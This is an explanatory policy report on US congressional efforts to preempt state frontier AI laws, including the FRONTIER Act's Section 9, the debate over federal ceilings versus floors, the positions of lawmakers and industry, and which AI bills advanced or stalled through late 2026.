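States have moved faster than Congress on frontier models, chatbots and deepfakes. State legislatures considered 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, Broadband Breakfast reported, citing a count by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a tech trade group. Developers want Congress to replace many of these laws with one national standard, and a bill's chances of passing often depend more on how it would affect state law than on its safety rules.

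### The 99–1 vote

Republicans first tried to block state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill of a kind that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. Cruz promoted a Senate version that tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) warned that both versions would block state laws on frontier models, such as New York's RAISE Act, then still a bill, and could also block laws on much more ordinary software.

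Blackburn, whose state of Tennessee protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with Cruz and then withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. That margin overstates senators' enthusiasm for state laws, because Cruz voted for removal after his compromise collapsed and has pursued preemption since. In December, House leaders tried and failed to add preemption to the annual defense bill.

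### Pressure from the White House

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving some of the money in a federal broadband grant program.

Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC pointed out within days that an executive order can't repeal a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission tried a different theory, asking for comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act is "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission had no power to preempt state law either.

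The pressure on states has had effects. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and in May, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law based on notifying people. EPIC said the new law dropped many safety and testing requirements. In February the White House told a Utah Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative. Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*, it was unclear whether the administration would also challenge the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws.

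On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Its framework would stop states from regulating AI development. The White House also advised Congress against creating a new federal body to write AI rules. The FRONTIER Act seems to conflict with that advice, because it would give a new under secretary a long list of rules to write.

### Three years in the June draft

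Obernolte and Trahan's June draft offered federal rules in exchange for preemption. Section 121 would have barred state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. States could still have regulated a model once a company deployed it, and general laws on privacy, civil rights and product liability would have continued to apply.

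In an interview with Hendrix (2026) in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, Trahan said she would accept preemption only with the strongest possible federal standard, because preemption without a meaningful standard amounted to a moratorium. She wanted the time limit to force Congress to review the law, which it had never had to do with Section 230.

Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office named two California laws that the draft would preempt. It would override all of AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, which requires large AI companies to watermark generated images, audio and video. Her office described the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as "federalized" rather than preempted, but Roll Call noted that the bill made no such distinction.

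The federal draft's frontier AI provisions closely tracked three state laws, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. But the draft would have prevented those states from strengthening their own laws.

A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the freeze in a letter dated 16 June and warned that the industry would "weaponize" it in court. Their worry is plausible because development and deployment are hard to separate. For example, if a state barred chatbots from encouraging suicide, a company might argue that it could comply only by retraining its model, and that the law therefore regulated development.

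### What the FRONTIER Act would override

The July bill has a narrower clause, but no end date. Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives text would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosing how they test for and manage catastrophic risks;
- undergoing outside audits or getting certificates or other approvals connected with those risks;
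- reporting safety incidents to a government.

States could still enforce laws that don't single out AI developers. They could also regulate businesses and people who use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own agencies' purchases.

The preemption in the introduced bill would last until Congress changed the law, but some accounts give it the June draft's time limit. For example, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia objected at a panel on 1 December that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

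The table compares the likely effect of each version on some existing state rules. Trahan's November revision is known only from a summary.

| State rule | June draft | FRONTIER Act | Trahan's revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans and incident reports in California, New York and Illinois | Federal rules replace them for three years | Probably overridden, with no end date | Survive where they are more protective |
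| Illinois's yearly outside audits | Same | Same | Same |
| Whistleblower protection in state frontier laws | A federal ban on retaliation replaces it | Probably survives, since it isn't one of the three areas | Probably survives |
| California's training-data summaries | Overridden for three years | Probably survive, since they aren't about catastrophic risk | Probably survive |
| New York's chatbot rules for minors | Survive, as rules on deployed products | Survive, under the exception for minors | Probably survive |

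The clause's effect on the three frontier laws depends partly on the word "new". If it means "adopted after the federal law", California could go on enforcing its 2025 statute. If it means "beyond what federal law requires", much of the statute would be preempted. The second reading better fits the sponsors' promise of a uniform national standard and the clause's ban on enforcing such laws as well as adopting them. But the ambiguity would almost certainly lead to lawsuits, because it is in the most disputed part of the bill. Congress could avoid them by listing the laws it means to replace.

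The clause would also apply to some companies that the rest of the bill does not regulate. Alder, the small invented developer, trained its model with too little compute to have any federal duties. Yet the section on incidents covers reports about any "AI model", so a state might be unable to make Alder report stolen weights, in which case Alder would not have to report the theft to anyone. A court could avoid this result by relying on the section's heading, which mentions only frontier AI.

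Section 9's preemption covers disclosure, audits and reporting, but not direct limits on what a developer may do. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down fully. That requirement doesn't fit neatly into any of the three areas, so Section 9 might bar a state from requiring a safety plan but let it require a shutdown switch. Developers would argue that a shutdown law interfered with the federal scheme as a whole, and they might win.

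### A ceiling or a floor

Preemption can set a ceiling, which stops states from demanding more than federal law does, or a floor, which lets them demand more but not less. Suppose Illinois gave developers 24 hours to report that they had lost control of a model, while the federal deadline was 72 hours. Under a ceiling, a developer would have 72 hours everywhere. Under a floor, it would have 24 hours to tell Illinois and 72 to tell the federal government. Under either system, the federal deadline would override a state deadline of 15 days.

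As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would prevent states from setting stricter rules than the federal ones in its three areas. The version Trahan summarized on 19 November would allow stricter state rules. She may advance that version without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues.

His reluctance is understandable because Rep. Obernolte's office promoted the July bill as a way to prevent "a patchwork of state regulations", which a federal floor would allow. Trahan may be able to pass a floor in a Democratic House, but in the Senate it would need votes from Republicans, who have less reason to support a bill without a uniform standard.

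A floor also requires someone to decide which law protects people more. One state might require reports within 24 hours but only when someone is hurt, while the federal law allows 72 hours but also covers near misses. Comparing each requirement separately would help, as would letting states enforce any rule a company can follow without breaking federal law. Butler suggested something similar at the December panel, where he wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts.

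### What different lawmakers want in return

Cruz is the leading advocate of light regulation, which he considers essential to beating China. His SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let AI companies ask the White House science office to waive or modify federal rules that delay a product. A waiver would last two years, and a company could renew it for up to ten years in total. Applicants would have to describe the risks to health, safety and consumers and explain how they would manage them. The act would not override state law, so Cruz still needs a separate preemption bill. In the talks with Thune and Klobuchar, he discussed pairing preemption with a duty of care.

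Blackburn, who had helped kill a moratorium that offered her side too little, centered her own plan on children, creators and conservatives. Her long discussion draft, released in March 2026, would combine online safety rules for minors with the NO FAKES Act's protection of voices and likenesses, require audits for political bias, and end Section 230. In return, it would override state laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models and many state laws on digital replicas. However, each added provision brings new opponents, and repealing Section 230 alone would set much of the internet industry against the bill.

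The lawmakers most concerned with catastrophic risk disagree about preemption. Obernolte and Trahan originally treated preemption as part of a national safety system. Lieu, the main sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, co-chairs the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy. Hendrix reported that the commission's leaders said the June draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

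Hawley and Blumenthal's priority is holding companies accountable for harm, and both opposed the 2025 moratorium. Injured people usually sue under state law, so a broad federal override could take away that remedy before Congress had created another. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with Durbin, would set a federal floor and let states give victims stronger protection.

Sanders wants a national ban on developing superintelligence. States could add little to such a ban, so the usual dispute over a patchwork of state laws matters less for his plan.

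Conservatives also disagree about federal preemption. Rep. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Some Republicans object to the federal government taking power from the states even when states use that power to regulate business. A federal ceiling on state rules could therefore lose votes in both parties.

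### Trump and the September accord

Trump wants Congress to override state AI laws, but he resists the federal rules that might persuade Democrats to agree. In September he said that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president, according to Axios. A standalone preemption bill would need 60 votes in the Senate, so he probably can't get the override without accepting some federal rules. The June executive order on testing didn't change this, since the testing is voluntary.

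On 29 September Trump signed a White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to AP, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Like the FRONTIER Act, the accord relies on outside auditors, but a company that skipped an audit would risk embarrassment rather than the Act's fine of up to $1 million a day.

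The accord also can't preempt state law. A company that signed it must still follow the California, New York and Illinois laws, which are the state rules developers most want Congress to replace. But the accord may weaken the case for a statute among lawmakers who would rather first see whether the companies keep their promises.

### What industry, unions and safety groups asked for

CCIA argues for a national standard partly on cost. In November 2025, its chief economist used CCIA's own assumptions to estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, so the figure depends almost entirely on whether state laws slow adoption. Two other trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the June draft.

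The AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, and the consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge were among the groups that questioned the draft's preemption clause. ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Its president, the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, said the draft would turn the current minimum standard into a federal maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but thought it protected too little to justify overriding the states.

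Some of this criticism softened in July. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute called the FRONTIER Act the strongest federal proposal so far, but it still wanted state laws to remain until their federal replacements were ready.

OpenAI published its own blueprint on 2 June, two days before the House draft. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examined it provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. OpenAI proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would adopt the common features of the three state frontier laws and then preempt the states. Developers would publish safety plans and undergo annual outside audits. CAISI would evaluate models before release but couldn't block their release, and a company could release its model if the evaluation missed its deadline.

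OpenAI's support for the state laws included endorsing the Illinois bill, SB 315, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. However, adopting rules that a company has already accepted requires little of it, while preventing stricter ones could benefit it a lot. Khan's main objection is that Congress can preempt state laws with a single sentence, but CAISI would need years to develop some of the tests the blueprint relies on, including tests for loss of control.

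She also points out that the blueprint limits preemption to laws addressing "the same frontier safety risks" without defining the phrase. Companies and states could spend years in court over whether a law concerns frontier safety or ordinary consumer protection. Eight days later, Anthropic published a different framework that would let the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests.

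### The case for one national rule

A developer can't sensibly train a separate version of a frontier model for each state, so the strictest state can end up setting the rules for everyone, including people who have no vote there. The federal government also has classified intelligence about foreign attackers and weapons that state legislatures lack. If a model could help someone attack the power grid, a national decision about its safety makes more sense than several state decisions.

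The complaint that state laws form a patchwork is weaker for frontier models than for AI in general. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the California, New York and Illinois laws share a core template, to which Illinois adds a required audit and stronger internal channels for whistleblowers. Crowell & Moring says the three laws have effectively created a national compliance standard. Future laws may diverge more, but a company that can comply with one of these three can probably comply with the others without much extra work.

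Matt Schruers, CCIA's chief executive, gave a better example of conflicting rules at the December panel. Some state online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages, while others restrict the personal information companies would use to do so. He argued that such conflicts hurt small businesses most. Section 9 wouldn't solve this problem, though, because it preserves state laws that protect minors. Most of the 131 state laws in CCIA's count probably also fall outside the bill's three areas.

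The best argument for supporters of federal safety rules to accept preemption may be political. Preemption is what the industry and many Republicans most want, so Democrats can trade it for requirements that would otherwise never pass. A federal law that brought audits and incident reports to all 50 states could protect more people, even if it barred states from setting stricter rules, than a bill that allowed stricter state rules but never passed.

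### The case for leaving states free to act

While Congress was still debating, states wrote the frontier rules that the House bill borrows. If a new danger appeared in 2028, states couldn't add duties in the areas a federal ceiling covers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary could update the minimum requirements for safety plans and ask for more detail in incident reports, but couldn't lower the thresholds to cover more companies. States also provide a backup when federal officials lack staff or don't want to enforce the rules. If the federal statute is too weak, letting states help enforce it is a poor substitute for letting them write their own rules.

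State regulation of frontier AI has limits. Most states have no law on it, and their attorneys general have little experience testing models for biological or hacking risks. A badly written state rule could also lead every developer in the country to do wasteful paperwork.

ARI warned that the override would begin before the federal audits do. It would also begin before federal safety plans are due. If the president signed the July bill on 1 March 2027, the override would take effect that day, but Cedar wouldn't have to publish a federal safety plan until 1 March 2028. If courts read the clause as covering existing laws, no state could enforce its own safety-plan rule during that year. Congress could keep each state rule in force until the matching federal duty began. Developers would have to follow state rules for a little longer, but the largest companies must already comply with California's.

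## Which proposals advanced and which stalled

Congress has enacted one of the proposals described above, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images. No bill that would put binding duties on frontier model developers has cleared a committee in this Congress. The table groups the main proposals by the furthest stage they are known to have reached by early December 2026.

| Furthest stage | Proposal | Date |
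|---|---|---|
| Enacted | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Signed 19 May 2025 |
| Passed one chamber | DEFIANCE Act | Senate, January 2026 |
| Passed one chamber | SAFE BOTs and AWARE Acts, within the KIDS Act | House, 29 June 2026 |
| Passed one chamber | Ratepayer Protection Act, on data centers' power costs | House, 16 September 2026 |
| Approved by committee | GUARD Act | Senate Judiciary, 30 April 2026; reported 11 May |
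| Approved by committee | Ten AI bills, mostly on research and voluntary standards | House Science, 25 June 2026 |
| Approved by committee | USA Act, on international technical standards | House Science, July 2026 |
| Approved by committee | CHATBOT Act and Youth AI Privacy Act | Senate Commerce, August 2026 |
| Introduced | Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act; NO FAKES Act | March and April 2025 |
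| Introduced | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | May 2025 |
| Introduced | S. 2938 (Risk Evaluation Act); AI LEAD Act; CHAT Act; SANDBOX Act | September 2025 |
| Introduced | S. 5061 (Secure AI Development Act) | 21 July 2026 |
| Introduced | FRONTIER Act; AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July 2026 |
| Introduced | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | September 2026 |
| Draft or announcement only | Great American AI Act; AI AGENT Act | 4 and 29 June 2026 |
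| Draft or announcement only | Cantwell's framework | 7 October 2026 |
| Draft or announcement only | Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act | Summary released 19 November 2026 |
| Never introduced | Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar text | Talks stalled by 29 September 2026 |

None of the frontier bills appears to have had a hearing on its own text. The "Rogue AI" hearing in September examined an incident and what Congress might do about it.

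### The House Science package

Obernolte and Trahan's June draft ran to 269 pages, and as a single bill it could have gone to as many as eight House committees. The House Science Committee approved ten AI bills on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), and approved the USA Act at a separate markup, according to committee records. Saxena's report that Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into 11 bills, which cleared the committee in July, is therefore slightly off on the dates. "Split" is also a little misleading, because five of the 11 bills probably predate the draft. The House numbers bills in the order members introduce them, and those five have low numbers.

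The committee's own summary, House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*, describes what the ten June bills would do. Five of them bear most directly on the subjects of the larger bills:

- The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI into law, rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and bar it from making or enforcing rules.
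- The AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act would have NIST run a voluntary program for collecting reports of AI vulnerabilities and failures.
- The READ AI Models Act would have NIST write templates that developers could use to document their models, a voluntary cousin of the FRONTIER Act's model cards.
- The Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act would support research and voluntary standards for detecting and labeling AI-made content.
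- The CREATE AI Act would give researchers and students access to computing power and data that they could not otherwise afford.

The other six cover federal datasets, university AI programs, AI literacy in schools, workforce training, measurement of data centers' energy and water use, and technical standards. None of the eleven appears to impose requirements on AI developers.

That made them easy to support. The committee approved the CAISI bill 29 to 0, and only two members voted against any of the ten, each opposing a single bill. But the committee reached agreement partly by leaving disputes for later. The CAISI bill would authorize $20 million a year, twice the maximum Congress gave the center for 2026. Obernolte called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew his amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. Rep. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, wanted the data-center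 bill to cover effects on nearby communities. She told the committee that the majority had threatened to pull the bill if she offered her amendment, so she didn't. Two other Democratic amendments, both to the education bill, failed on recorded votes, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*.

By mid-September none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. "It is a frustratingly slow process," Obernolte said at the time.

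The draft's safety rules became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which was referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July. Obernolte hoped for a hearing there in November and thought the draft's parts could then be recombined into one bill for a floor vote in December. Neither seems to have happened. LegiScan, a private bill-tracking service, lists no action on the bill after the referral, and accounts from November and December mention no committee action. The bill did gain cosponsors, from five at its introduction to 11 by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring.

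### Nineteen days in the Senate

Thune controlled the Senate floor and Cruz controlled the committee, which gave their talks with Klobuchar an advantage the FRONTIER Act lacked. The talks sped up after the summer's incidents. On 10 September, Gold reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. On 15 September, Reuters reported that they were still debating its central duty of care. A day later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, described the window for action before the midterms as "essentially shut".

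The talks had stalled by 29 September. Cruz and Klobuchar told Everett and Gold that the committee would not act before the election. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz said, so any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and January. None appears to have taken place.

Only Cruz has given an explanation on the record. Punchbowl published an anonymous account blaming disagreements with Anthropic over the power to block models. Both could be true, since a developer's objections can give undecided senators a reason to withhold support. Trump's remark on 14 September that existing powers were enough probably also hurt the bill's chances, because it gave Republicans less reason to take a difficult vote on a bill he might veto.

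The delay set the negotiators back by more than a few weeks, because in January Thune will lose control of the floor and Cruz will lose his committee chairmanship. Cruz is already talking about the next Congress, in which he hopes the parties will find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to the AP report that WFTV published.

### The lame duck and the defense bill

On 16 September, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Johnson to cancel a scheduled recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. After the election, the annual defense authorization act was the most promising vehicle for them, because Congress passes one every year and leaders settle the final text among themselves.

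The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The final bill was still under negotiation in November. Sen. Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat on the committee, expected negotiators to settle it at the same time as defense spending, Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported.

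The AI provisions with the most momentum concern chips. Lau and colleagues describe revised language from four export-control bills, one of which would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Both Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported adding chip restrictions. Public accounts of the negotiations don't mention safety plans, model testing or incident reports. Negotiators could still add such provisions late, but no committee has marked up the bills they would start from.

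### Democrats' plans for January

In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring, and voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centers. A September poll by AP and NORC found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Democrats can fairly claim a mandate to act, but the exit poll combined AI and data centers, and voters angry about a data center's effect on their electricity bills may have no opinion on who should audit frontier models.

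Trahan's position is much stronger than it was in July. Her party will control the House, and Rep. Frank Pallone of New Jersey is in line to chair Energy and Commerce (Keith, 2026, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*). She could get her revised bill through the House without Obernolte, who has not yet agreed to her changes, but the bill would be harder to sell to Senate Republicans if he withdrew his support.

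In November, House members launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Its co-chairs are two Democrats, George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, and one Republican, Nathaniel Moran of Texas, who cosponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Its more than two dozen members plan to help write bills and to act as a rapid-response group when an AI system malfunctions. A caucus is an informal group that can't issue subpoenas or mark up bills, so its influence will depend on whether its members sit on the relevant committees.

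The argument over a select committee is about who gets those powers. Hickenlooper withheld his endorsement in the race for Democratic leader while pressing both candidates for a plan to regulate AI from the first day. Van Hollen, who backed a joint committee, lost the race. Sen. Ron Wyden, the incoming Finance Committee chair, said he would want to see the specifics. Sanders, who expects to chair the health and labor committee, didn't endorse the idea either. Schumer's spokeswoman said he was working with the incoming committee heads on an "ambitious AI agenda", which suggests he means to leave the bills with them. In the House, incoming Speaker Jeffries declined as recently as October to rule out a select panel.

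A single committee would suit a bill like the June draft, which crossed so many committee jurisdictions that it had to be split up. But many select committees can only investigate and recommend, and a new one would need members, staff and rules before it could do that. If Democrats want a bill early in 2027, an existing committee that already has a draft would probably be faster.

Investigations will compete with legislation for committee chairs' time. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects lawmakers' statements about the inquiries they intend to open. Nvidia and chip exports dominate the statements from late November. Pallone, whose committee would handle Trahan's bill, was one of four senior Democrats who wrote to Trump about Huang on 24 November.

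Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told AP that Democrats might benefit from aligning their proposals with the White House's March framework. AP lists the framework's aims as protecting children, holding down electricity costs, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship and educating people about AI. Catastrophic risk isn't among them, so following this advice would help the chatbot bills much more than the FRONTIER Act. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits, was more hopeful. She saw "real dealmaking potential in the next Congress" because the public is more engaged and state laws are adding to the pressure.

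### What the successful bills have in common

Most of the bills that advanced fall into two groups. Some, including the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the DEFIANCE Act and the GUARD Act, impose binding duties but address harms that are easy to describe and have victims legislators don't want to vote against. The House Science bills don't involve such victims, but they don't require companies to do anything they don't want to do, and one committee could handle all of them.

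The frontier bills have neither advantage. They would impose costs on some of the world's richest companies to prevent disasters that mostly haven't happened. Supporters can cite the Hugging Face attack as a real incident, but its victim was a software company, and nobody died. The FRONTIER Act also raises the issue of preemption, which divides people who agree on its safety rules.

This pattern explains committee votes much better than it explains new laws. An earlier bill, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, would, like the CAISI bill, have set up a government center for evaluating AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google endorsed it, as did safety groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation. It cleared House Science on 11 September 2024 (House Science Committee, *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act*, 2024) but went no further. The committee approved nine AI bills that day,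 including this one (Hendrix, *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*, 2024). Two years later, the same committee unanimously approved a similar bill, with less than four months until the end of September and barely six until the Congress expired. Rep. Zoe Lofgren of California, the committee's top Democrat, hoped the House would take up the new package before then (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills*).

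Bills with sympathetic victims have also stalled. The DEFIANCE Act would help many of the same people as the TAKE IT DOWN Act and passed the Senate without objection, but it has been pending in the House since January. A committee approved the GUARD Act 22–0 more than seven months ago, but the Senate has not passed it. The TAKE IT DOWN Act may have fared better partly because First Lady Melania Trump campaigned for it. The election deepfake bill is narrow and bipartisan, and a Senate committee approved it in 2024, but it never became law. Hickok and Rotenberg list it among several AI bills that had support from both parties but failed while Schumer was majority leader.

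A bill can pass one chamber almost unanimously and still stall in the other. The Ratepayer Protection Act, which would make state regulators consider whether large data centers should pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need, passed the House 417 to 3. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats then blocked it in a 57–43 vote, short of the 60 needed to end debate. S. 2938 was referred to only one committee, Senate Commerce, but has sat there for more than 14 months.

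The permitting overhaul is the clearest exception among the proposals that advanced. It was broad and contentious, had no particular victims, and skipped the usual House hearings and markups. Even Rep. Brett Guthrie, the Energy and Commerce chairman, called it "not perfect" in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *House Passes Permitting Reforms to Lower Costs and Unleash American Energy* (2026). It passed because negotiators in both parties had agreed on a text and leaders in both chambers were willing to give it floor time. Leaders also backed the Senate AI talks, but there was no agreed text. The House Science bills had agreement but did not get floor time.
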